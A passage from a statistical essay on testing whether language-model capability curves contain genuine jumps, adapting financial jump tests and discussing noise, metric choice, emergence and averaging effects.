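The binomial formula describes the luck of drawing one set of questions rather than another. If every checkpoint takes the same test, an unusually easy set raises all the scores together, and most of this error cancels when we subtract one score from the next. The increment then depends only on the questions whose answers changed. If a share g of N questions goes from wrong to right and a share l goes from right to wrong, independently of one another, the variance of the increment is

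(g + l − (g − l)²)/N

If each checkpoint were tested on 1,000 new questions and accuracy were 50%, an increment would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If every checkpoint were tested on the same 1,000 questions, and 2% of answers went from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, the standard deviation would be 0.63 points. The range on ARC Challenge is consistent with about 3.5% of answers changing from one checkpoint to the next.

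Reusing questions is therefore much better for a jump test, but the increments describe only those questions. If a model learns something that helps with an unusually large share of them, the jump will overstate the gain in the wider skill.

If the scoring program always takes the model's most probable answer, testing the same checkpoint twice gives the same score, so there is no measurement error in the usual sense. Scores still fluctuate between checkpoints because training keeps changing the model's parameters, and on some questions a right and a wrong answer are so close in probability that the model switches back and forth between them. The noise therefore consists of real but temporary changes in the model.

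Adding questions to a benchmark may not remove the noise in its scores. Heineman and colleagues recalculated their results on random subsets of the benchmarks and found that reliability improved up to roughly 1,000 questions, with diminishing returns for some benchmarks after that. Of the six benchmarks they compared, the largest, a machine-written set of more than 30,000 questions, had the most noise between checkpoints. A random subset of 300 questions from ARC Easy, the simpler companion of ARC Challenge, had less noise.

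The errors don't shrink with the square root of the number of questions, as they would if answers switched independently, so many answers must be switching together. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, has low statistical error for its size but high noise between checkpoints, perhaps because a slight general shift towards "yes" changes many answers at once.

### Noise that persists, and single bad scores

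The errors need not be independent. A shift towards "yes" might last for several checkpoints before it fades. If successive errors have correlation φ, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the correlation between neighbouring increments becomes

−(1 − φ)/2

For φ = 0.5 this is −0.25, and the ratio is 1.03 instead of 1.13. Increments two apart are now slightly correlated, but their correlation of −φ(1 − φ)/2 is never stronger than −1/8. That raises the ratio by less than 1%, so skipping one increment still works well.

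There is little direct evidence about φ. Heineman and colleagues treat successive scores as independent and normally distributed when they calculate how many checkpoints are needed to estimate noise, but they don't report the correlation. They also measured how often small models ranked training datasets in the same order as larger ones. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints raised agreement on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. This suggests that the errors at least vary between checkpoints, since averaging couldn't have helped if every checkpoint had the same error.

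The assumption of normal errors fails in at least one case. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets of five from the last 30 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and compared the standard deviation of each subset's scores with that of all 30. On most benchmarks, every subset's standard deviation was less than twice the full set's. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this held for only 83% of subsets. Any given checkpoint is absent from five sixths of all subsets of five, so a single outlying score that accounted for nearly all the variation would explain the result. Judging by the overall noise level, that score would differ from the others by roughly an eighth of the average score. An evaluation that failed halfway could produce such an outlier.

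A single bad score of this kind would cause a false flag. If it is off by x points, it creates adjacent increments of x and −x. When these dominate the series, RV is 2x² and BV is (π/2)x², so the ratio is 0.79, low enough for a flag in a run of 36 or more increments. Skipping one increment when forming the products in BV makes a false flag more likely, because the two large increments no longer multiply each other and the ratio falls towards 0, as it does for a true jump. The remedy is to check the next score, which stays near the new level only if the model has acquired a skill.

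### Paths with a longer memory

The path itself can have dependent increments, not just the errors added to it. It may then not be a semimartingale, and if it isn't, the theory behind the test doesn't apply. Barndorff-Nielsen, Corcuera and Podolskij (2011) studied this case in *Multipower variation for Brownian semistationary processes* after computing bipower ratios for a large set of atmospheric turbulence measurements and finding them consistently above 1. This was unexpected because the ratio for a semimartingale, with or without jumps, can't tend to anything above 1 as the data become denser.

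In their model, each random shock continues to influence the path after it arrives:

Y(t) = ∫ g(t − s) σ(s) dW(s)

The integral runs over the whole past, and g is the weight of a shock of a given age. If g behaves like a power δ of the age for very recent shocks, with δ between −1/2 and 1/2, the correlation between neighbouring increments tends to

r = 2^(2δ) − 1

At δ = 0 the increments are uncorrelated, as in a semimartingale. For negative δ, a shock's effect is greatest at first and then fades, so increments tend to reverse. For positive δ, the effect builds up, and increments tend to continue in the same direction. Barndorff-Nielsen and colleagues proved that the bipower ratio then converges to the expression derived above, √(1 − r²) + r arcsin r.

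*Feasible Inference for Stochastic Volatility in Brownian Semistationary Processes* (Murray, Veraart and colleagues, 2021) notes that δ = −1/6 corresponds to Kolmogorov's scaling law for turbulence. At that value, the correlation is −0.21 and the ratio is 1.02. As δ approaches −1/2, the ratio approaches 1.13, the same value as for pure measurement error, and as δ approaches 1/2, it approaches 1.57.

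Training could plausibly have either kind of memory. A model may do slightly better on chemistry questions shortly after a batch of chemistry texts and then lose some of the gain, which would make increments reverse. Momentum in the optimiser carries part of each update into later ones, which pushes successive updates in the same direction. With common settings, this effect fades within some tens of updates, so it should hardly matter for checkpoints a thousand updates apart.

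One could in principle adapt the test by comparing the ratio with the value expected under the observed correlation instead of 1. Outside the semimartingale case, absolute sums such as RV need rescaling by a factor that depends on how smooth the path is. Murray and colleagues developed ways to estimate this factor from data. The factor cancels in the bipower ratio, so the ratio is more convenient here than either of the sums in it.

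But a jump would itself distort the estimated correlation. If the true correlation is −0.5 and a jump doubles RV, the estimate is close to −0.25, so the comparison value would be 1.03 instead of 1.13. Barndorff-Nielsen and colleagues also obtained a normal distribution for the error in the ratio only for negative δ, so their result gives no critical value for paths whose increments tend to continue in the same direction, the more worrying case for a model that is steadily learning.

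A ratio clearly above 1 on a capability curve means that something other than independent diffusion dominates the increments, possibly noise, memory or a trend. It isn't evidence that the curve has no jumps.

### Repeated scores

Repeated scores can produce the opposite error. Suppose a model's score wanders without any jumps, but every second checkpoint repeats the previous score, perhaps because someone filled in missing evaluations with the last known value. The increments might then be 2, 0, −1, 0, 3, 0. Every product of neighboring increments is zero, so BV is zero and the path appears to consist entirely of jumps.

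Share prices stay the same when nobody trades. In *Jumps or staleness?*, Kolokolov and Renò (2023) found that 16% of five-minute returns and 34% of one-minute returns were exactly zero for 442 large American companies from 2003 to 2022.

They model staleness by letting each price repeat the previous one with probability p and otherwise catch up with the true price. RV remains correct on average, because the first increment after a stale period contains all the movement missed in the meantime. BV shrinks because many products contain a zero, and the larger increments after stale periods only partly make up for it. If repeats occur independently, their formula gives these ratios for a path without jumps:

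| Share of repeated prices (%) | Bipower ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.34 |

Kolokolov and Renò simulated days of 78 five-minute returns without jumps. When 10% of the returns were zero, a bipower test at the 1% level gave a false alarm on 26% of days. When more than 40% were zero, it gave one on almost every day. After correcting for stale prices, which produce zero returns, they found far fewer jumps in real share prices than earlier studies had reported.

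Kolokolov and Renò also think staleness explains why Christensen and colleagues found so much more jump variation in five-minute returns than in individual trades. It can't be the whole explanation, because the jump share was even higher in 15-minute returns, and zero returns become rarer as the spacing grows. In Kolokolov and Renò's data, the share of zero returns falls from 16% at five minutes to 12% at ten. Fast continuous movements still better explain why the jump share was higher at 15 minutes than at five.

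### Small tests and hard tests

A capability curve can contain many zero increments even if nobody copied scores. On a test of 50 questions, each answer is worth two points, and the score stays the same whenever as many answers become right as become wrong. Suppose 3.5% of answers change between checkpoints, as on ARC Challenge, with gains and losses equally likely. If the changes are independent and successive increments are too, we can calculate the share of zeros and the ratio to expect without a jump.

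| Questions in the test | Points per question | Zero increments (%) | Bipower ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5 | 56 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 2 | 33 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1 | 22 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.99 |

With 100 increments and a threshold of 0.87, a typical run without a jump would trigger a flag on the 50-question test but not on the 1,000-question test. If answers switch back and forth instead of changing for good, neighbouring increments are negatively correlated. This raises the ratio somewhat and makes a false flag less likely, but skipping one increment removes that protection.

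These zeros distort the ratio less than stale prices do. If a third of prices were repeats, the ratio would be 0.53, not 0.84. A stale price hides movement that later appears in one large increment, but when the score on a small test doesn't change, the gains and losses have cancelled, so there is no hidden movement to appear later.

The same difference matters for Kolokolov and Renò's correction. They drop the zeros and divide each remaining increment by the square root of the time since the last change, reasoning that the underlying price kept diffusing while the recorded price stayed still. They warn that this can overcorrect when the zeros arise because prices move in whole cents, and they compare the size of the price step with the standard deviation of the price change. This ratio is 18% for a typical share. In their simulations with 10% stale prices, the corrected estimate of jump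 variation was more accurate until the ratio reached about 70%. With the same rate of changed answers, the ratio is 17% for a test of 1,000 questions and 76% for a test of 50, which is above that level.

Scores on hard tests stay at exactly zero for long stretches. An unbroken stretch of zeros adds nothing to RV or BV, so the ratio depends on the rest of the run. The theory requires volatility to stay positive, but the adjusted statistic partly allows for a first half spent at zero. Its variance term Q/BV² is then about 2 instead of 1, which has the same effect as halving the number of increments.

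Isolated successes are a more serious problem. Suppose a model usually solves none of 30 competition problems but now and then gets one right by luck. Each lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 points, and the score falls back to zero at the next checkpoint, so the increments are 3.3 and then −3.3, with zeros on either side. The ratio is 0.79, as for a single bad score, so the test reports a jump unless the run is short. If the model instead learns one problem at a time and keeps each, its increments are single steps separated by zeros, and the ratio is 0. The score does move in jumps, but they may reflect only the size of one question.

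The staleness correction is particularly unsuitable here. If a score stays at zero for 49 intervals and then rises by 30 points in the fiftieth, the correction divides the rise by √50, leaving 4.2 points. This treats the gain as random variation accumulated over fifty intervals, when it may be the jump the analyst wanted to find. A larger test, or one that includes easier versions of the same problems, deals with the zeros without this side effect.

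### Small errors in long runs

Noise and zeros can partly cancel. Errors in the scores might raise the ratio by 10% while coarse steps lower it by as much, leaving it at about 1, as in a jump-free series with neither problem. Whether a remaining error of a few per cent matters depends on the length of the run. A test of 100 questions gives a ratio of about 0.93 without any jump. With 100 increments, this is above the threshold of 0.87. With 400 increments, the threshold is 0.94, so the same ratio would be a statistically significant but false sign of a jump.

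Huang and Tauchen warn of a similar problem with testing years of data at once. Adding days at the same spacing reduces the random error in the ratio but not any bias that comes from the spacing, so the bias eventually outweighs the random error. The same can happen when someone tests a training run as one long window.

Shorter windows avoid this problem, but running more tests makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst splits a run of 1,000 increments into ten windows and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% if the windows are independent. Testing each at the 0.5% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but it also lowers the threshold in a window of 100 increments from 0.87 to 0.80, so only larger jumps would count.

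## Whether the jump is in the model or in the score

The shape of a capability curve also depends on the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. The dispute about metrics began with curves that plot capability against model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) answered that many of these sudden gains came from the researchers' choice of metric.

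### How a harsh metric bends a smooth curve

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. The expected number of wrong tokens is 20 × (1 − p).

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right (%) | Wrong tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
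| 0.80 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82 | 0.2 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99, a slightly smaller improvement, adds 70. A short test exaggerates the contrast, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.80 will more often than not score exactly zero on 50 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula, with a per-token loss that falls smoothly as models grow. They acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but the formula reproduced the published curves well. They then tested it on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the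 number of tokens one must add, delete or change to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had found on BIG-bench appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit when the right option has the highest probability. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. The paper's check on Google's LaMDA models is more direct. Abilities that looked emergent under multiple-choice grade no longer did under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

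Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced sudden gains on purpose. The average error of small networks that compress and reconstruct images fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, the score rose sharply. So a metric alone can create an apparent jump, although this doesn't prove that it created any particular one. They say they aren't claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

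When checkpoints are dense, the bipower test is less likely than a person looking at the curve to mistake this kind of smooth improvement for a jump. If p rises from 0.80 to 0.99 in 19 steps of 0.01, the increments in whole-answer accuracy grow from 0.3 to 15 percentage points, but the bipower ratio is only 1.29 and the test doesn't flag a jump. The test can make this mistake when checkpoints are so sparse that most of the gain falls between two of them.

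### Thresholds that remain under smooth metrics

The main reply came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which plots scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. It uses intermediate checkpoints and two knowledge tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Accuracy stays near chance until the loss falls below a certain level, then improves. The same threshold appears when accuracy is replaced by the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score, so a pass-or-fail metric can't fully explain the threshold.

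However, a threshold of this kind is not necessarily a jump in the mathematical sense. A score that stays flat and then climbs steadily is continuous, so with enough checkpoints the bipower test should not detect a jump. The reply can therefore be right about emergence without supporting the claim that a jump occurred.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* has evidence from single training runs, which is closer to what the test needs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues gave Pythia models short tasks, such as continuing a repeated list of digits, and recorded the probability of the correct next token. This probability stayed very small, then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Imposing the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one recovered most of the gain, so something specific had changed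 inside the model during those 1,000 steps.

The metric is continuous, but it can still hide progress. A probability that climbs from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks flat on a chart, although its natural logarithm has risen by 4.6. Each task was also measured on a single example, partly because performance on different examples rises at slightly different times and an average would blur the rise.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* provides weaker evidence. It studies a 3.6-million-parameter model that learns to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Vocabulary statistics showed a transition that the loss curve didn't. But a word counts as correct only if all its characters fit together, so the count of correct words has the same weakness as the 20-token answer.

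By 2026, few people defended either extreme. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses both the metric argument and the loss thresholds, and adds the objection that some apparent abilities may come from in-context learning. Zhao's monograph on deep-learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats emergence as a hypothesis with several possible causes, including the metric and the formation of a new mechanism. It recommends that researchers replace exact match with a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove worked examples from them before accepting a claim of emergence.

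### A jump survives rescaling

We can separate the two explanations mathematically. Applying a smooth, strictly increasing function g, such as the logarithm, to the score Y can change the size of a jump but can't remove it. If Y jumps from a to b, then g(Y) jumps from g(a) to g(b), and these values differ because g is strictly increasing.

Rescaling also keeps a steep continuous rise continuous, but it can make the rise as gentle as one likes. If the score follows a strictly increasing curve y(t), rescaling it by g, the inverse of y, gives g(y(t)) = t, which is a straight line.

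The argument still holds when the path fluctuates randomly. By Itô's formula, the rule for transforming a diffusion, the rescaled path has volatility g′(Y)σ, some extra drift, and jumps at the same times as the original. So if the path has no jumps on one of these scales, it has none on any of them.

Multiple-choice grade is a step function of the probability of the right option, so it is not a rescaling of this kind and can jump even when the probability changes continuously. On a two-option question, the grade goes from 0 to 1 when that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. On a long test, though, the questions usually cross the threshold at different times, which spreads out the change in the overall score.

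This suggests running the bipower test on both accuracy and log-probability, and distrusting a flag that appears only in accuracy. Suppose the log-probability of a 20-token answer rises by 3 in each of ten intervals, from −30.2 to −0.2, and is flat before and after. The accuracy per token rises from 0.22 to 0.99. The probability of the whole answer is 0.01%, 0.2%, 4% and 82% at the last four checkpoints of the rise. The bipower ratio for this whole-answer probability is 0.08, so the test reports a jump. For the log-probability, which rises steadily, the ratio is 1.41 and the test reports no jump.

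### Why finite spacing weakens the check

The theorem applies to complete paths, but real curves are measured only at checkpoints. The test can't distinguish a jump from a smooth rise that starts and finishes between two checkpoints. Rescaling the score doesn't help, because the increment stays isolated on every scale.

Rescaling the scores can also hide a real jump. For example, suppose the scores are 20, 21, 22, 60, 61 and 62. No score lies between 22 and 60, so a strictly increasing function can map the six scores to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which removes the jump. Taking logarithms can hide a jump unintentionally. If the probability of an answer jumps from 50% to 90%, its logarithm rises by only 0.59, which is a fifth of one ordinary step in the earlier example. A test on the logarithmic scale could easily miss that change.

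An analyst should therefore choose the scales before seeing the curve. If the results differ between scales, it is sensible to evaluate more checkpoints around the rise rather than assume the logarithmic scale is right.

A further problem is that neither accuracy over a whole test nor average log-probability determines the other. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on each of two two-option questions. It gets both right, and its average log-probability is −0.51. If the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.4, accuracy drops to 50%, but the average log-probability is still −0.51, since 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6. There can therefore be a real sudden change in one average and none in the other. Comparing the scales question by question avoids this problem.

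### How averages hide jumps

A smooth average score doesn't rule out sudden learning either. As with the 67 BLiMP categories, K equal jumps at different times add only 1/K as much to the quadratic variation as a single jump of the same total size.

The next table applies this to a gain of 40 points on top of a diffusion with a standard deviation of 5 points. The last column roughly estimates how many increments a run needs before the expected ratio falls below the 5% threshold, if the skills arrive at random times and the scores contain no errors.

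| Skills | Squared jumps | Ratio in the limit | Increments needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.02 | Fewer than 10 |
| 10 | 160 | 0.14 | 35 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.61 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 110,000 |

For large K, detecting the jumps takes roughly a hundred times as many checkpoints when there are ten times as many skills. No realistic checkpoint schedule would be dense enough to reveal a thousand small jumps in an average.

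This may be the normal state of language models. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, which they call quanta, starting with those used most often in the training data. If the frequency of use follows a power law, the total loss also falls smoothly as a power law, even though the model learns each chunk suddenly.

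Suppose the k-th most common skill lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k². After the model has learned the first n skills, the rest can still lower the loss by about 1/n in total, and the squares of their contributions add up to about 1/(3n³). Dividing this by the square of the total gives 1/(3n), so the remaining skills produce as little jump variation as 3n equal skills with the same total would. That is about 30 equal skills after the first ten and 300 after the first hundred. Visible breaks in the loss should therefore come mostly early in training, when the bump from induction heads appears.

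The evidence for the model is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its prediction on toy datasets. They also used gradients to sort a language model's behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the predicted power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, which is the relationship that matters here. The original model assumes that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, and an alternative in the 2025 paper seems to fit published results better.

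Averages can also make a gradual change look sudden. Zhao points out that a decline on easy questions may hide progress on hard ones. If half the questions are easy and the score on them falls from 80% to 60% while the score on the hard half rises from 0% to 20%, the average stays at 40%. Once the decline stops, the average starts to rise, even though the score on the hard questions has been rising at the same rate throughout.

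### Looking for hidden breakthroughs

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra tried to recover the jumps that averages hide. They first tracked the loss on each example separately, which reveals a skill that only some examples require. But one example can depend on several skills, so they also split each change in its loss by the direction in which the model's weights had moved.

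When a model moves a small distance, its loss changes by approximately the sum, over all directions, of the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. Suppose the model moves 0.1 units in each of two directions, with slopes of −3 and 2. The first movement changes the loss by −0.3 and the second by 0.2. The loss therefore falls by only 0.1, because the increase along the second direction offsets most of the improvement along the first.

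The POLCA method uses directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, and adds a correction for the curvature. It discards directions along which the average loss doesn't fall, since these mostly reflect oscillation. For each example and direction, it adds up the contributions over time to give a curve. A clustering program then groups examples with similarly shaped curves, in the hope that each group shares a skill.

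The first experiment used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The researchers knew which skills each output digit required, based on its position and whether it involved carrying a 1. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they involved carrying.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster (%) | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough (%) |
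| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 51.4 | 0 |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| POLCA | 97.3 | 35.5 |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2 | 3.1 |

Part of POLCA's improvement on carrying may come from having many attempts. POLCA produces clusters for up to 50 directions and the table reports the best of them, whereas ordinary loss allows only one attempt. Random directions, in the last row, do almost as well on carrying. They find few hidden breakthroughs, though, so the choice of directions matters for those.

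The word "breakthrough" is also stronger than the measurement justifies. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if, on average over the cluster, this comes after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the 35.5% reflects when the sharpest turns happened, not whether they were abrupt. The bipower test could help determine whether they were. The researchers computed the curves every 20 steps for 10,000 steps, which gives 500 increments and a threshold of 0.94.

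In the second experiment, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They had no list of skills to check against, so they labelled the clusters by parts of speech. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moved one way, while similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the other way. Opposite changes like these partly cancel in the total loss, so they can be even harder to see than jumps that merely happen at different times.

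The loss curves split by direction changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same examples stayed smooth. But the models were tiny, and the method needs both frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Someone monitoring a large run could more easily score separate skills on separate tests. This avoids some of the averaging but covers only the skills somebody thought to test.

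### Two peaks across random seeds

Two training runs can produce models with very different abilities even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that this explains many of the sudden gains that appear when performance is plotted against model size. They trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of failures and one of successes.

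Suppose failed training runs score 10% and successful ones score 90%. If the share of successful runs grows from 40% to 60% as models get larger, the average score rises only from 42% to 58%, but the most common score jumps from 10% to 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size may see a jump wherever one run fails and the next size up succeeds. The researchers got an abrupt curve with some random seeds and an almost straight one with others.

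The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token of each answer, so exact-match scoring alone didn't explain them. In a larger experiment, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and continued training from 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the half-billion-parameter model either scored near zero or reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The distribution of loss on these questions across seeds also had more than one peak, while that of the pretraining loss had only one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above the guessing level.

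Some of the underlying changes were also abrupt. In the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers. In a task about forming English questions, even the average jumped from near zero to about 80% when the share of helpful sentences in the training data reached 10%.

These curves run over model size or data mixture, not training time. Two peaks at the end of training don't show whether the successful runs jumped at some point or drifted away from the failures over thousands of steps. Baherwani and colleagues followed models over the course of training, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, while all ten seeds learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, though at different steps.

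### What repeated runs could add

When several runs are available, testing each one separately is better than averaging the curves first. If ten runs jump at ten different times, averaging them reduces the contribution of the jumps to a tenth, by the same arithmetic as for skills.

Testing several runs separately can also make up for low power. In Barndorff-Nielsen and Shephard's simulations with 288 observations, the test detected single jumps of the largest size 45% of the time and gave a false alarm about 6% of the time. At those rates, ten independent runs would produce at least three flags 90% of the time if every run had such a jump, and only about 2% of the time if none did. Requiring several flags protects against chance false alarms, but if the benchmark has too few questions or the checkpoints are too far apart, the resulting bias can produce the same false flag in every run.

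Differences in timing between runs are also useful because they can reveal detail finer than the checkpoint spacing. Suppose a transition takes 300 steps and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. If the transition starts at a random point between two checkpoints, there is a 30% chance that a checkpoint records an intermediate score. The chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten runs with no intermediate scores would therefore suggest a transition shorter than 300 steps, even though no individual run could show this. The argument assumes that the transition takes about the same time in every run and that noise doesn't obscure the intermediate scores.

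Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times. Resetting only the top of a trained model, as Zhao and colleagues did, costs far less. But in such runs the model relearns a skill when it still has most of what the skill requires, which could be much faster than learning it the first time.

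## How other detectors compare, and how to find out which works

Suppose a training run has 51 checkpoints and each score has an independent error of 1 point. Ability is constant except for one lasting 5-point gain halfway through. The gain would be obvious on a plot, but the bipower test would usually miss it, even when repaired by skipping one increment.

Each of the 50 increments contains two errors, so its variance is 2. The errors add about 100 to RV, and the gain adds 25. The skipped version of BV is about 114 after scaling up for the two products missing at the ends of the series. The ratio is therefore about 0.91 and the statistic about −0.8, well short of the critical value of −1.645.

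Comparing levels works far better here. The difference between the mean of the 25 scores before the gain and the mean of the 26 after it has a standard error of √(1/25 + 1/26) = 0.28 points, so a 5-point gain is about 18 standard errors. Every score after the gain is further evidence that it happened. Taking increments discards that evidence, because the gain appears in only one increment and the next 25 are the same as they would have been without it.

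Comparing levels has the opposite weakness, since a smooth trend registers as a shift. If the score had instead risen by 0.1 points in every interval, the two means would differ by 2.55 points, or 9 standard errors. The table gives the expected statistics for a 5-point gain that takes one interval, ten intervals or the whole run. All except the bipower statistic are in standard errors, and their thresholds allow for the number of places each method tests.

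| Statistic | 5% threshold | One interval | Ten intervals | All 50 intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bipower, skipping one increment | below −1.6 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Largest real change in one interval | 3.4 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Neighbouring averages of seven scores | 3.0 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Mean before and after the midpoint | 3.3 | 18 | 16 | 9 |

The two methods that average scores detect the jump easily, but they react almost as strongly to the ten-interval rise. Looking at single increments distinguishes the jump from the rise, though the jump only just passes the threshold.

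These figures assume that the fluctuations are temporary errors. If ability itself wanders, the ranking reverses. Suppose the scores have no errors but ability diffuses with a standard deviation of 5 points over the run. Even without a jump, the means of the two halves then typically differ by 2.9 points, which is ten standard errors by the calculation above. The bipower test allows for this wandering, and a 5-point jump produces a statistic of about −3.2, which clearly rejects the hypothesis of no jump.

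An analyst should therefore first find out whether fluctuations fade or accumulate. One way is to take a flat stretch of the curve and check how the variance of the difference between two scores changes with the distance between their checkpoints. The variance stays the same if the fluctuations are temporary errors and grows in proportion to the distance if they are a diffusion.

If the fluctuations fade, one can detect a change from the levels, then fit both a step and a ramp of adjustable length to examine its shape. In the example, the ramp's sum of squared residuals is lower than the step's by about 18 for a ten-interval rise, 9 for a four-interval rise and 6 for a two-interval rise. By chance, one extra parameter lowers the sum by more than 4 only about one time in twenty. Fitting both shapes can therefore distinguish a jump from quite a short rise, but the result depends entirely on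 the few scores recorded during the rise.

### Dating a single jump

The bipower test gives one result for a whole window, while the Lee–Mykland test gives one for each increment. The Lee–Mykland test divides each increment by a local estimate of volatility, calculated from BV over a window of preceding increments (Dumitru and Urga, 2012, *Identifying Jumps in Financial Assets*).

The largest of many normal draws is often well above 2, so the usual critical values would give far too many false alarms. Lee and Mykland use the limiting distribution of the maximum, called the Gumbel distribution. With correctly scaled increments, the 5% threshold for n of them is

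√(2 ln n) − (ln π + ln ln n)/(2√(2 ln n)) + 2.97/√(2 ln n)

This threshold is 3.4 standard deviations for 50 increments and 4.1 for 1,000. In the 51-checkpoint example, the increment that contains the gain averages 5/√2 = 3.5 standard deviations. This is close to the threshold, so the test would find the gain about half the time, depending on the errors in that increment. When it does, it also gives the gain's date, size and direction.

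A later version, in Lee and Mykland's *Jumps in Equilibrium Prices and Market Microstructure Noise*, averages the observed prices within consecutive blocks and compares each block's average with the next. Averaging shrinks the errors, while a lasting jump remains. Lee and Mykland recommend a block length proportional to the square root of the number of observations, which suggests blocks of about seven for 51 checkpoints. The gain then falls inside the fourth block, and the largest difference between neighbouring averages is 2.9 points, or 5.3 standard errors.

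If errors persist over several observations, they recommend using only every k-th one, which leaves little data when there are only 51. Their theory also ignores drift, which is safe for trades a second apart, but on a capability curve, a few intervals of steep learning move the block averages as much as a jump does.

Developers looking for new abilities also need to separate gains from losses. *Dynamic Asset Price Jumps and the Performance of High Frequency Tests* (Maneesoonthorn, Martin and Forbes, 2017) reviews several signed measures. Tauchen and Zhou's measure takes the square root of RV − BV, with negative differences set to zero, and gives it the sign of the day's total return. In the earlier example of ten increments with a jump of 9, RV − BV is 37.7 and the total change is 9, so the measure is +6.1, which has the right sign but is about a third smaller than the jump.

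Taking the jump's sign from the total change is risky on a capability curve. If a score gains 40 points over a run but abruptly loses 10 along the way, the total change is positive and the measure records the loss as a gain. To avoid this, one can add up only the increments that a Lee–Mykland type of test flags.

Jiang and Oomen's swap-variance test compares percentage returns with logarithmic returns. The leading term of its test statistic is proportional to one third of the sum of cubed log returns, so upward and downward jumps contribute with opposite signs. The test has a drawback for hard benchmarks, where a model may score zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

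### Locating a change in level or slope

Machine-learning researchers mostly use simpler methods, which tell them when a change happened on the assumption that there was one. Chen and colleagues look for the sharpest upward bend in a curve f. For a chosen distance Δ, they pick the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This formula subtracts the rise over the previous stretch from the rise over the next one to approximate the point of greatest acceleration. In the 51-checkpoint example with Δ equal to one interval, the formula's value at the correct checkpoint is 5 points on average. But the formula combines three errors, one of them doubled, so its noise has a standard deviation of √6, or 2.4 points. The largest value elsewhere is typically about 5 points too, so the formula will often give the wrong checkpoint.

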